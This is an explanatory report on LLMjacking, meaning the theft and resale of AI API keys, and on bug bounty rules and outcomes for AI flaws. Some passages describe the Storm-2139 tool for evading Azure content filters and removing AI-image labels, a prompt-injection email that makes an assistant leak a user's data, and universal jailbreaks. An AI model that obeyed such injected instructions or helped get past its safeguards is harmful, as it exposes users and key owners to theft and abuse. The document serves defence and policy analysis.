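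By 2026 the trade had become more specialised. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), by Google's threat researchers and its incident response firm Mandiant, describes some criminals who break in and collect access, and others who run "LLM mixers", services that pool stolen keys and sell the use of them. One such service, Jet Night, offers an "unlimited" plan for about $60 a month, according to *LLMjacking* (David, 2026), a summary of Google's findings.

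Google believes that Jet Night runs on stolen keys. Its low price is weak evidence, since a seller could also pass off a cheap model as an expensive one. Stronger evidence comes from an incident Google investigated, in which an attacker used stolen keys to make over 500,000 calls for the service in less than eight hours. Jet Night has also announced outages, which Google thinks occur when victims notice the theft and cancel their keys.

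### What the theft costs

Sysdig's first estimate, $46,080 a day, was a calculated maximum and not a bill that anyone received. It assumed that a thief would use Claude 2 without pause, at Amazon's limit of 500,000 tokens a minute, in four regions at once. Claude 2 cost $0.008 per thousand tokens of input and $0.024 per thousand tokens of output. Sysdig took the average, $0.016, so the daily cost was

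500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080.

The average is right only if input and output tokens are equal in number. If 90% of the tokens were input, the price would be $0.0096 per thousand tokens and the total would be $27,648.

Later reports include charges to real victims, and these are better evidence than a maximum.

| Source | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sysdig, first report, 2024 | $46,080 a day | Calculation for Claude 2 at full quota |
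| Sysdig (2024), annual review | $30,000 in three hours | One victim |
| Same review | Over $100,000 a day | Possible cost if nobody stops the theft |
| Google, 2026 | Over $100,000 in a day | Victims in Google's investigations |
| Google, 2026 | Up to $1 million in total | Some victims, before they cut off access |

Google sells cloud services and security, and firms call in investigators mainly when the damage is serious, so typical losses are probably smaller.

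A current bill depends on the number of tokens, their price and the time until somebody notices. The attack on behalf of Jet Night averaged at least 62,500 calls an hour. Suppose each call sends 20,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back, and an expensive model costs $5 per million tokens of input and $25 per million of output. The thief then uses 1.25 billion input tokens and 62.5 million output tokens an hour, which cost

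1,250 × $5 + 62.5 × $25 ≈ $7,800.

An owner who cancels the key after eight hours owes about $62,500. If the theft starts on a Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday morning, 60 hours later, the bill is about $469,000.

The news site BleepingComputer reported that a single victim was charged nearly $1 million. If that was the cost of the 500,000 calls, each cost about $2, compared with 12.5 cents in the example. Calls that include a long document or a whole programming session could explain the difference, as could a more expensive model.

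A reseller charging $60 a month would need almost 16,700 monthly subscriptions to cover $1 million of usage. The reseller can make money at that price only because the victim pays for the computing.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

The most detailed public account of resale comes from Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft found in late July 2024 that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate prohibited images. In December it sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group used.

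The amended complaint of 27 February 2025 names four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. Microsoft alleges that they controlled or had access to the group's tools and to stolen credentials. It also identified a person in Illinois but, because of possible criminal proceedings, dropped its civil claims against them while keeping the right to sue again. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) mentions a second American suspect, in Florida, and says the company was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors in the United States and elsewhere.

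According to Microsoft, the group consisted of creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several levels of service and price; and users. Buyers ran de3u, a program with a simple page for requesting images from OpenAI's DALL-E model. De3u sent each request to a version of OAI Reverse Proxy, the software that Sysdig had noticed. The proxy passed the request to Azure with a customer's stolen key, saved the image on a rented Amazon server and returned it to the buyer.

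The tools also helped buyers get around Azure's content rules. De3u tried to stop Azure from rewriting prompts and told users when Azure rejected one, so they could learn which wording worked. The system could also remove the hidden label that identified an image as AI-generated. Microsoft says the defendants made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Three of the seven alleged users apparently broke no content rules, so some people may have wanted only free access.

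Microsoft's two accounts of how the group got the keys do not quite match. In its public statement, Microsoft says that members used credentials "scraped from public sources". In its complaint, filed the same day, it alleges systematic theft from several customers but says that precisely how the defendants obtained all of the keys is "unknown". It adds that at least one defendant had been active on a site for trading data from break-ins. The complaint is safer to rely on, since lawyers have to justify what they tell a court. Public code was probably one of several sources of keys.

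These are still allegations. Microsoft could examine requests on its own servers, so its evidence is stronger on how the group used the keys than on who did what. The claim that one proxy had more than 3,500 users is weaker still, because it comes from an anonymous email that Microsoft published, and the company had received several messages from suspected members who were trying to blame each other. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme* relies on Microsoft's statement for these events, so it does not confirm them independently.

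A preliminary injunction means that a judge thought Microsoft was likely to win, but it is not a finding that the defendants did what Microsoft alleges. The public record shows no final judgment. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists no coverage of the case after January 2025. Microsoft's list of its cases, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, calls the group FizzDogg and reports the seizure of its domains but no arrests. The list includes arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt from other cases, so Microsoft would probably have reported any arrests or sentences in this one.

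### Which protections limit the loss

Short-lived credentials are the best defence against keys left in public code. Microsoft advises customers to use Entra and role-based access for live services, or to monitor who has their API keys and replace them regularly. If a credential expires after an hour, a thief who finds it the next day cannot use it, even if the owner has not noticed the leak. GitGuardian's figure for unrevoked secrets suggests that many owners never act on a leak. But an intruder who stays on the server can keep requesting new credentials, just as the agency's own program does.

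Narrow permissions limit what a thief can do with a working key. If the travel agency's assistant needs one model in one region, its key should not be able to call or enable others. This restriction would have stopped the thieves who enabled extra models in 2024, but it does not prevent heavy use of the model the agency needs. Accepting requests only from the agency's own servers would block a reseller's proxy, unless the thief sent the requests through one of those servers.

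Automatic revocation cancels a key as soon as it is detected in public code, whereas GitGuardian emails the code's author, who then has to cancel it. Automatic revocation can stop the owner's service without warning, and it works only if the detector recognises the key's format. It also misses keys that never appear in public, such as those stolen by the LiteLLM malware. Owners of these keys have to watch for unusual use. Sysdig recommends logging prompts in full and setting alerts for the faulty requests that thieves send to test credentials. Logging may also deter some thieves, because OAI Reverse Proxy's developers say the tool will not use Amazon keys that have logging switched on.

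A spending cap limits the loss however the thief obtained the key. The cap must block further requests, because an alert sent on Friday evening may go unread until Monday. A lower quota also limits the loss. In Sysdig's example, a limit of 50,000 tokens a minute in one region would have reduced the maximum cost from $46,080 a day to $1,152. However, a thief who uses up the allowance also cuts off the key owner's customers. Giving each application its own key and cap confines the interruption to the application whose key was stolen.

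## What bug bounty rules cover and what they pay

A bug bounty programme can reduce a weakness only if its rules cover it. The rules set out which weaknesses are in scope, what the company pays and which tests researchers may run. Companies have disagreed about whether a prompt injection or a jailbreak counts as a bug.

### How 264 vendors take reports

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) examined the policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products. They took the names from nine product lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm, and assigned each company to its most important category, so a company that sold both a foundation model and a coding assistant counted as a model provider. Gartner's customers use the lists to choose suppliers, so the sample leaves out most small firms that have only added a chatbot bought from another company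 to their website.

To find each vendor's policy, the researchers looked for security.txt, a standard file in which websites list their security contacts. They also checked the platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, searched the web and read the vendor's site. About 40% of the vendors paid for reports, 16% accepted them under published rules without paying, and 8% gave only an email address or similar contact. The researchers found no public channel for the other 96 vendors (36%). They may have missed a few channels, but an outsider with an urgent report would probably miss them too. Only 8% of model providers had no channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data science platforms.

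Only 48 vendors mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. That is 18% of the sample, or 29% of the 168 vendors that took reports. The researchers divided the relevant passages into 422 units, each containing one idea, and sorted them by theme. As a check, two of them sorted the same 100 units independently. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement),

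which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. The result was 0.816, and one researcher then sorted the remaining 322 units alone. The team also used archived web pages to trace 205 changes to AI rules between 2018 and August 2025.

### What the acceptance rates count

The study's acceptance rates are shares of the times that policies mention an issue, and most issues have few mentions.

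| Issue | Mentions | Accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a company's model) | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucinations (false statements a model presents as fact) | 7 | 1 | 14% |

The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucinations, or about one in six, but its table and main text give one in seven. Changing one policy would move the rate for prompt injection by seven percentage points. At most ten of the 264 vendors, fewer than 4%, explicitly accepted prompt injections.

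Policies accepted flaws described by their result, such as access to another customer's data, in 29 of 32 mentions (91%). The wording of a report may therefore affect whether it is accepted. A programme may refuse a report that reads "I jailbroke the assistant" but accept one that reads "I read another customer's file", even if both describe the same prompt.

Vendors gave several reasons for excluding issues. Eight required a demonstrable effect on security, and seven considered the behaviour normal for a language model. Five said the problem could not be reproduced consistently, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch it.

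Thirty-three programmes published what they paid for AI flaws. Twenty used their ordinary price scale, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most other flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None set a higher maximum for AI flaws than for the worst conventional ones.

### Three profiles

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three groups and call 46 of them proactive. Nine of these 46, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, explained which AI reports they wanted and why. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, added AI products or flaws to existing lists. The other eight, which included OpenAI at the time, directed AI issues to a separate form or address and paid nothing for those reports.

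There were 115 vendors that had not updated their policies to address AI. Such vendors may still fix AI flaws. For example, the company behind the coding tool Cursor fixed a flaw that let a prompt injection run code, although its policy did not mention such flaws. For 49 of the 115, the platform that ran the programme had added AI categories to its report form, but a finder still could not tell whether the vendor would accept a report in those categories.

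The remaining 103 vendors are classed as "restrictive", which is misleading because 96 of them have no reporting channel. Only seven expressly refused AI reports, and one, the bank Nubank, described its refusal as temporary.

The researchers then compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database involving 47 of the vendors. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports on such content. The policies focused on technical flaws, as did papers at four leading security conferences.

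This mismatch is only weak evidence that the policies have the wrong priorities. The database over-represents cases that attract publicity, and offensive answers attract it more easily than quietly repaired flaws. Offensive answers, however important, may also be a matter for the people who train the model.

Policies tended to lag behind research. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor explicitly put such attacks in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay for prompt injection is harder to measure. The study's earliest example is a rule from the software company Asana, which it dates to March 2020 in one place and June 2020 in another. Both dates are surprisingly early, since the term came into general use in 2022. Some vendors may also have accepted AI flaws under general rules before their policies named those flaws.

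### OpenAI's payments since 2023

OpenAI opened its bounty programme on 11 April 2023, three weeks after ChatGPT had shown some users other people's data. It offered $200 for minor findings and up to $20,000 for exceptional ones, and Bugcrowd managed the reports (OpenAI, 2023). According to TechTarget, the programme covered exposed API keys from the start.

By July 2024 OpenAI listed $200 to $6,500 as the usual range for rewards, with the same maximum. Its rules also excluded programs that ChatGPT ran in its Python sandbox, because running code there was an intended feature. To qualify, a finder had to show that the code had run outside the sandbox.

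OpenAI raised its maximum bug bounty payout to $100,000 in March 2025 for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings" (OpenAI, *Security on the Path to AGI*, 2025). In November 2026 it added bonuses for well-documented reports and for researchers who keep contributing, which can bring the total to $172,000 (Pogorelec, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026).

Very few findings will earn that much, so the increase in the ordinary payment ranges matters more to most finders. The midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, and an ordinary critical flaw in ChatGPT, Codex or the programming interface can now earn a base payment of up to $30,000.

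Two further programmes cover problems that the security programme leaves out. In March 2026, OpenAI launched the Safety Bug Bounty for misuse and safety risks that may not qualify as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). It pays up to $7,500, according to Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. The other programme concerns biology and pays for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across a whole set of questions. OpenAI doubled the top reward for this programme from $25,000 to $50,000 in July 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

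### Whether a model's misbehaviour is a bug

OpenAI's original rules excluded most complaints about what the model wrote. OpenAI argued that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often require substantial research. It directed reports of these issues to a feedback form, where its researchers could use them to improve the model. OpenAI's argument relies on an unstated assumption that a bounty programme should pay only for discrete problems that can be directly fixed.

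The first premise is reasonable for most jailbreaks. To reject duplicates, triage staff must be able to tell whether two reports describe the same flaw. If ten people use ten different stories to get forbidden content from a model, it is unclear whether they have found ten flaws or one. But conventional software can also have this problem. Attackers could get around PandasAI's code filter in many ways, and the flaw still received a CVE number. Some attacks on models are also quite distinct. EchoLeak needed a particular link format and Teams service, so Microsoft's staff could have recognised a second report of it.

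The second premise is true of the model more often than of the service around it. Training may never end prompt injection, but developers can stop a particular leak by removing a permission or blocking a route by which data gets out, as Microsoft did for EchoLeak. They have fewer ways to stop a rude answer because the harm is in the text itself.

The unstated premise is the weakest, because a company can benefit from learning about a problem it cannot repair, for instance by withdrawing a risky feature or warning its customers. However, if a company paid $500 for every new wording that gets past a safeguard, somebody could use a program to generate 1,000 of them overnight, and the company would owe $500,000 for what may be a single weakness. It needs a way to group reports before it can offer money for them.

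Piao and colleagues describe an opposing view that judges a flaw by its outcome. If a command leaks private data, the service has a vulnerability, whether the attacker used an SQL injection or a prompt injection. The victim loses the same data either way, and the company has the same reason to pay for the report.

OpenAI's original rules allowed for this view by accepting issues with the model's output that had an "additional directly verifiable security impact" on a service in scope. The two sides could therefore agree about many leaks, and they mainly disagree about harmful text that crosses no security boundary. Piao and colleagues compare a model that produces such text to a spell-checker, which nobody expects to refuse to correct an abusive letter. The comparison is convincing for rudeness but less so for instructions on making a biological weapon, because a spell-checker can't supply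 knowledge that the writer lacks.

### How the answer changed

The Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of attacks in which someone else's text takes over a user's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. OpenAI no longer requires these attacks to qualify as conventional security flaws, but they must work at least half the time.

That threshold makes reports easier to check. If staff repeat an attack ten times, one that works half the time will fail on every attempt with a probability of only

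0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001.

An attack that works one time in ten has a probability of 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 of failing ten times in a row, so staff could easily conclude that it doesn't work. The threshold also excludes some dangerous attacks. If a criminal sent a planted email to 1,000 employees and all of them asked their assistants about it, the criminal could expect about 100 leaks from an attack that works one time in ten.

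Part of the 2023 argument still holds. OpenAI may pay for problems outside the listed categories if there is a direct path to user harm and the report includes "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Ordinary jailbreaks remain out of scope.

The biology programme accepts jailbreaks as an exception. It deals with the counting problem by setting the challenge in advance, so a prompt either defeats it or doesn't. OpenAI learns how strong its safeguards are even if no single fix follows. The top reward is higher than the $30,000 base payment for an ordinary critical flaw. However, OpenAI selects the participants and requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement, so outsiders can't see how often the safeguards failed.

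Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also describe abuse risks as "often inherent to product features", but Google pays people who show that protections against large-scale misuse are missing. Google gives the example of a tool that finds which of a user's contacts have joined a social network. The tool is useful, but without a limit on lookups, a spammer could use it to build a huge database. Piao and colleagues took their title from the sentence about inherent risks and treat it as a reason for excluding reports, but in Google's rules it introduces the kind of report the programme accepts.

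### Google, Anthropic and Microsoft

Google (2023) published criteria for AI reports in October 2023. By March 2025, its abuse rules covered prompt injections that a victim could not see and that changed the victim's account or property. The rules excluded jailbreaks and false answers in a user's own session. Google's reasons, quoted by Piao and colleagues, were that a jailbreak affects only that session and that preventing all jailbreaks may be "completely infeasible". Google paid up to $13,337, depending on how much harm an attack could do and how likely it was. For example, an attack that required access to the victim's device would score lower for likelihood.

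Google announced a separate AI bug bounty programme on 6 October 2025 (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, it covers flaws that have interaction with a model as an integral part. SecurityWeek reports that Google pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product and up to $15,000 for one that extracts sensitive data.

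| Company | Reports it invites | Payment | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Harmful actions by a model, theft of sensitive data, help with phishing, model theft | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses for quality | October 2025 | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Anthropic | Safety concerns about Claude; universal jailbreaks | Up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak | 2025 | Piao and colleagues; Quinn |
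| Microsoft | Described types of AI flaw, including model theft and inputs that reliably cause a very unexpected output | Based on a severity scale for AI flaws that it revises often | August 2025 | Piao and colleagues |

The three companies differ most on jailbreaks. Anthropic paid for universal jailbreaks because it thought outsiders could help improve its safeguards, while Google excluded jailbreaks that affected only the user who entered them. Microsoft's severity scale is closer to conventional practice, with categories that finders can compare with their results.

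These rules can change quickly. According to Quinn, Google and Microsoft had both extended their programmes to outside open-source code that affects their cloud services. But Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google stopped taking product reports in its own open-source programme in October 2026.

### What researchers may do without legal risk

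Computer crime laws often depend on whether the owner of a system permitted access, so testing a company's servers can be risky even for well-meaning researchers. A safe harbour clause is a company's promise to treat research under its rules as authorised. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI vulnerabilities but in only 18% of the others. Many policies ask researchers to obey all applicable laws without naming any, which does little to help them work out whether a test is legal.

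The July 2024 rules gave safe harbour to research on both security flaws and model behaviour, although most research on model behaviour earned nothing. Researchers could therefore study jailbreaks with some protection but no payment. According to SecurityWeek, the Safety Bug Bounty follows the security programme's rules, with additions.

OpenAI offered safe harbour only to researchers who used only their own accounts and stayed within the listed systems. Anyone who came across other people's data had to stop, report the flaw at once and delete all copies. A researcher whose agent went on exploring a live database, as CodeWall's did at McKinsey, would probably lose protection under such rules. A company also cannot give permission on behalf of others, so OpenAI tells researchers who test connections to outside tools to follow the terms of the companies that run those tools.

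The conditions limit which flaws testers can find. OpenAI forbids them to disrupt its systems, so they may not try Zhao and colleagues' 47-minute slowdown on ChatGPT. A researcher can test for leaks between customers by using two accounts they control, but may not try to reconstruct a stranger's prompt. Outsiders can study such flaws more easily on a private copy of the software, which they can set up for vLLM but not for a company's unpublished server program.

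Companies also differ on when researchers may publish a flaw. OpenAI's rules required them to keep it confidential until the company authorised disclosure, which it aimed to do within 90 days. According to *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google asks only for reasonable notice and time to fix the problem, a policy it sums up as "we buy bugs, not silence". Google's approach makes it harder for a company to hide an embarrassing report.

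### Where three reports would go

Suppose a researcher finds three problems with an AI assistant. In the first, a prompt makes it insult the user. In the second, an email with hidden instructions makes it send the user's private data to a stranger. In the third, changing a number in a web address opens a file that another user uploaded.

| Finding | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Rude answer | No bounty; feedback on the model | No bounty; separate channel for content problems |
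| Email that sends data out | Safety Bug Bounty, if it works at least half the time | AI programme, as theft of sensitive data |
| Another user's file opened | Security programme | General programme |

OpenAI gives rude language as an example of a jailbreak it will not pay for. Anthropic invited reports on model safety in general, but it offered money for a universal jailbreak, and getting a model to produce a single insult would fall far short of that.

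The email resembles an example from Google's own list, in which an injection summarises all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*. Google would pay up to $15,000 for it in a flagship product. OpenAI would pay at most $7,500 if its safety programme's limit has not changed since launch. OpenAI's staff can move reports between the safety and security programmes, so a finder who also identifies an ordinary flaw, such as an image link that the service should have blocked, may qualify for the higher security payments.

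The opened file is the simplest case. Under OpenAI's safety rules, reports of any access beyond a user's permissions go to the security programme, where a critical flaw can earn $30,000 before bonuses. Google's general programme covers nearly all of its web services that handle sensitive user data. If the researcher had instead obtained the file by getting the assistant to fetch it, the report would belong in Google's AI programme, because the model would be an integral part of the flaw. For Anthropic and Microsoft, the closest evidence is the vendor study, in which every policy that mentioned data access or authorisation flaws put those flaws in scope.

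An email from a stranger and a changed web address could expose the same document, but OpenAI's published maximum payment for the web address flaw is four times that for the email flaw. The difference may reflect how hard each flaw is to find or fix, but it gives researchers less reason to look for the email attack.

All of this assumes that the company with the bounty programme also runs the assistant. If the travel agency had built the assistant on a model supplied by OpenAI, OpenAI could not correct the agency's file permissions, and the agency might have no way to receive reports. Piao and colleagues recommend that such companies either accept reports and forward those that concern the model, or tell researchers which supplier they use and where to find its policy.

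## Studies and records of how bug bounties perform

Companies publish rules that set out what they offer to pay researchers for, and studies of older programmes measure what these offers bring in. Since early 2026, several operators have also described what happened when AI tools made reports almost effortless to write.

### What higher rewards bought Google

In July 2024 Google raised its main bounty programme's rewards, which had hardly changed since 2013. The maximum for flaws in its most important systems went from $31,337 to $101,010, while the maximum for the least important stayed the same. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months that began with it. They worked at Google and could use its internal records. They removed duplicates and counted only reports that reviewers had classed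 as vulnerabilities, which left 957 flaws from 487 researchers.

After Google raised its rewards in July 2024, it received reports of about 13 more flaws a month, a rise of 37%. To test whether the higher rewards were the cause, the team fitted one line to the monthly counts before July 2024 and another to the counts from then on, and measured the gap between the lines at that month. For all flaws, the gap was about ten a month, with a margin of error from −8 to 28, so the total might have risen anyway. For the most important systems, the gap was 2.3 a month, which was unlikely to be due to chance. Two other Google programmes with unchanged rewards had no significant rise.

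The team also calculated the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage change in flaws found divided by the percentage change in the average payment.

| Kind of flaw | Found per month, before and after | Average payment, before and after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | 9.9 and 15.3 | $2,292 and $7,558 | 0.24 |
| Report of exceptional quality | 1.5 and 4.7 | $5,064 and $13,017 | 1.34 |

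An elasticity above 1 means that finds grew faster than payments. The estimate of 1.34 is uncertain, with a margin of error from 0.36 to 5.39. For the most important systems, the estimate was 7.24, with an even wider margin.

The table also allows a rough comparison with hired staff. Each additional flaw of high or critical severity cost Google

(15.33 × $7,558 − 9.88 × $2,292) ÷ (15.33 − 9.88) ≈ $17,100,

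if the higher rewards caused the whole increase. This is more than twice the new average payment because Google also paid the higher rates for flaws it would have received anyway. An engineer who costs $205,000 a year costs about the same per month, so hiring one would be cheaper only if that person found more than one additional serious flaw a month. The comparison leaves out the cost of triage, which would favour the engineer. But Google owes outsiders nothing when they search and find nothing.

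After Google raised its rewards, the number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, but the higher rewards attracted a small group of very productive ones. Researchers who already took part found more flaws in the most important systems. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants find a flaw by chance while using Google's products and care little about the exact reward, while a few professionals go where the pay is best. Google was the only large company to raise its rewards in that period, so some of the productive newcomers may have come from competitors' programmes. If every company raised its rewards at once, each would probably gain less.

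### Why finds fall as a programme ages

Bounty hunters also move to newer programmes. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, collected the dates and amounts of rewards from 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Most discoveries came within weeks of a programme's launch. After that, the typical rate fell in proportion to

t^−0.4,

where t is the time since launch. In week 32 the rate is 32^−0.4 = 0.25, a quarter of the rate in the first week, and after a year it is about a fifth. Single programmes can differ greatly from this curve. Twitter's rate of discovery stayed almost constant, and that of the Russian social network VKontakte peaked months after the launch.

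Maillart and colleagues explain the fall by the limits of each hunter. Everyone brings particular skills and habits, finds the flaws that these reveal, and then has a harder time. Rewards for later finds are higher on average, but not by enough. If each discovery lowers a hunter's chance of making another by 20% and raises the next reward by 10%, the expected payment changes by a factor of

0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88.

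After ten discoveries, the expected payment falls to 28% of its original value, and a new programme with easy flaws looks more attractive to researchers. To keep the expected payment constant, the company would have to raise the reward by 25% after every discovery. Recruiting new researchers may work better, since the number of flaws found grew faster than the number of researchers taking part.

### How far this applies to AI services

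The findings of both studies should apply fairly well to ordinary flaws in an AI service, such as a missing login check or an unchecked web address. Companies change these services often, and each new feature gives hunters fresh code to search, much as a new programme does. OpenAI seems to expect this, since Pogorelec reports that it plans short campaigns with separate bonuses for testing newly launched features.

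The effect of higher rewards is harder to predict for prompt injection, because they might bring in many rewordings of the same attack, whereas Google could count distinct flaws. HackerOne's *3 Signals You Can’t Ignore from the 2025 Hacker-Powered Security Report* puts yearly growth at 210% for valid AI reports and 540% for prompt injection. HackerOne sells bounty services, and these growth rates partly reflect how many customers have started to accept such reports.

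The bigger obstacle is that both datasets come from a time when people wrote nearly all the reports. The Google team ended its main analysis in December 2024 partly to keep the later spread of AI tools from affecting the results.

### Programmes that stopped paying in 2026

Companies were already wasting effort on invalid and duplicate reports before AI tools became common, as *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023) noted. The open-source project curl, maker of a widely used data transfer program, ended its bug bounty on 31 January 2026 after almost seven years. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, called this an attempt to reduce "terror reporting" in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). He had first tried milder measures, according to LWN. Reporters had to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Banned users could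 open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. The project concluded that money gave people "too strong incentives" to invent problems, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. Curl still accepts reports but no longer pays for them.

Nextcloud, which makes software for sharing files, suspended payments for a similar reason. heise online's *Due to AI* reports that the company now accepts AI-assisted findings only from people who have checked them by hand and can prove it with screenshots.

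Google tightened the rules of its open-source bounty programme twice before closing it to most reports, according to *Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program* (Rudra, 2026). In March Google's engineers complained of AI-generated reports that contained invented details or described real coding errors with little effect on security. Google then began to require reports on its most important projects to include either proof that a memory error could be reproduced or a repair that the project had already accepted. In April it stopped rewarding reports of flaws in less important projects. On 1 October it stopped accepting reports of flaws in any of the projects' own code, apart from some that affect its cloud products.

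Google still accepts reports about how it builds and distributes the software, such as reports of exposed credentials for publishing a package. Google said that "the vast majority" of the automated reports were not valid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). It plans to redesign the programme and has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

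The Internet Bug Bounty, a HackerOne project that pays for flaws in open-source software, stopped taking reports at the end of March. HackerOne said AI had made discovery faster and broader, and the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had shifted. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes the statement and names Node.js, a system for running web applications, among the first projects to lose their payouts. Affected projects may be receiving more reports of real flaws than their volunteers can fix.

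Intel's suspension of its paid bug bounty programme is weak evidence for either problem. Intel had paid up to $100,000 for a flaw and now runs a programme without rewards, but it gave no reason for the change (Downing, 2026, *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw*). The German news site Hartware suggested that AI-written reports might be responsible, but labelled this as speculation (Westphal, 2026, *Intel hat Belohnungsprogramm für Fund von Sicherheitslücken offenbar eingefroren*).

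### How many reports, and how many real flaws

HackerOne's head of operations dates the surge in reports to February 2026, when more capable AI models and tools came out. Lee's *Navigating the AI Wave* puts the increase at more than 100%. Public programmes received more of the additional reports than private ones, and those covering open-source code were especially affected. Several people may scan the same public code with similar tools and report the same flaw. People working independently can also report the same flaw, as two teams did with Vanna.AI, but shared tools make such duplicates more common.

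The software company Elastic used to receive 600 to 850 reports a year. In the first half of 2026 it received more than 1,390, according to Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*. A senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes for a typical report, so reading them all would take 695 to 1,390 hours, roughly one person's full-time work for those six months.

The share of valid reports can hold steady as submissions rise. One bounty platform, apparently HackerOne, said that submissions rose by 76% in the year to March while the valid share stayed at 25%, according to the Financial Times' *Bug bounty businesses bombarded with AI slop* (2026). Its customers therefore received 76% more valid reports as well as 76% more invalid ones. Google described a smaller valid share in its statement, but published no exact figure.

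### The arithmetic of triage

If a fraction v of the reports is valid and each report takes h hours to check, a company spends

h ÷ v

hours of triage on each real flaw. The number of reports cancels out, so higher volume raises the cost per flaw only if the valid share falls. The table uses invented numbers for a company that spends one hour on each report.

| Month | Reports | Real flaws | Hours of triage | Hours per real flaw |
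|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | 100 | 25 | 100 | 4 |
| Ten times the reports, same valid share | 1,000 | 250 | 1,000 | 4 |
| Ten times the reports, twice the real flaws | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Ten times the reports, no more real flaws | 1,000 | 25 | 1,000 | 40 |

Even if the time spent per flaw stays at four hours, the company must find another 900 hours a month. It must also fix 250 flaws instead of 25. If each repair takes ten hours, the repairs would take 2,500 hours of engineers' time. HackerOne described this kind of shortage in open-source projects. The bounty bill would also rise tenfold.

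A company that does not add staff builds up a queue. One employee working 140 hours a month clears 140 reports, so 860 remain after the first month and 2,580 after three. If the employee reads them in order, a genuine warning that arrives then will wait more than 18 months, and an attacker may find the same flaw in the meantime.

### Fewer reports, better proof

Since 27 July 2026, GitHub has run a public bug bounty programme and an invitation-only one, which it presents as a way to reward quality over quantity (GitHub, 2026). It pays $10,000 for a critical flaw in the public programme and at least $30,000 in the private one. The public programme previously paid $20,000 to $30,000 or more, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Newcomers without a record of good reports on HackerOne may submit up to four reports at first.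 A researcher qualifies for the private programme with one critical finding, two of high severity, four of medium severity or seven of low severity.

This fits the finding that a few skilled people supply much of the value, but it also makes GitHub less attractive to skilled people who have not yet submitted reports there. A limit on each account also does little to stop someone who can open many, since a person with 50 new accounts could still submit 200 reports.

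Apple has capped the number of reports a researcher may have open. *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026) reports concern that the cap could delay credible reports. A researcher who had found several real bugs would have to hold some back until Apple had dealt with the others.

Asking for better proof raises the share of valid reports without turning anyone away. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* describes how Google now prefers short reports in its Android and Chrome programmes, with a reproducer (a file or program that triggers the flaw). Engineers can run the reproducer instead of judging a long argument that a language model may have written. Some individual rewards fell, but Google expected to pay more in total in 2026 than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025.

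### Language models as triage staff

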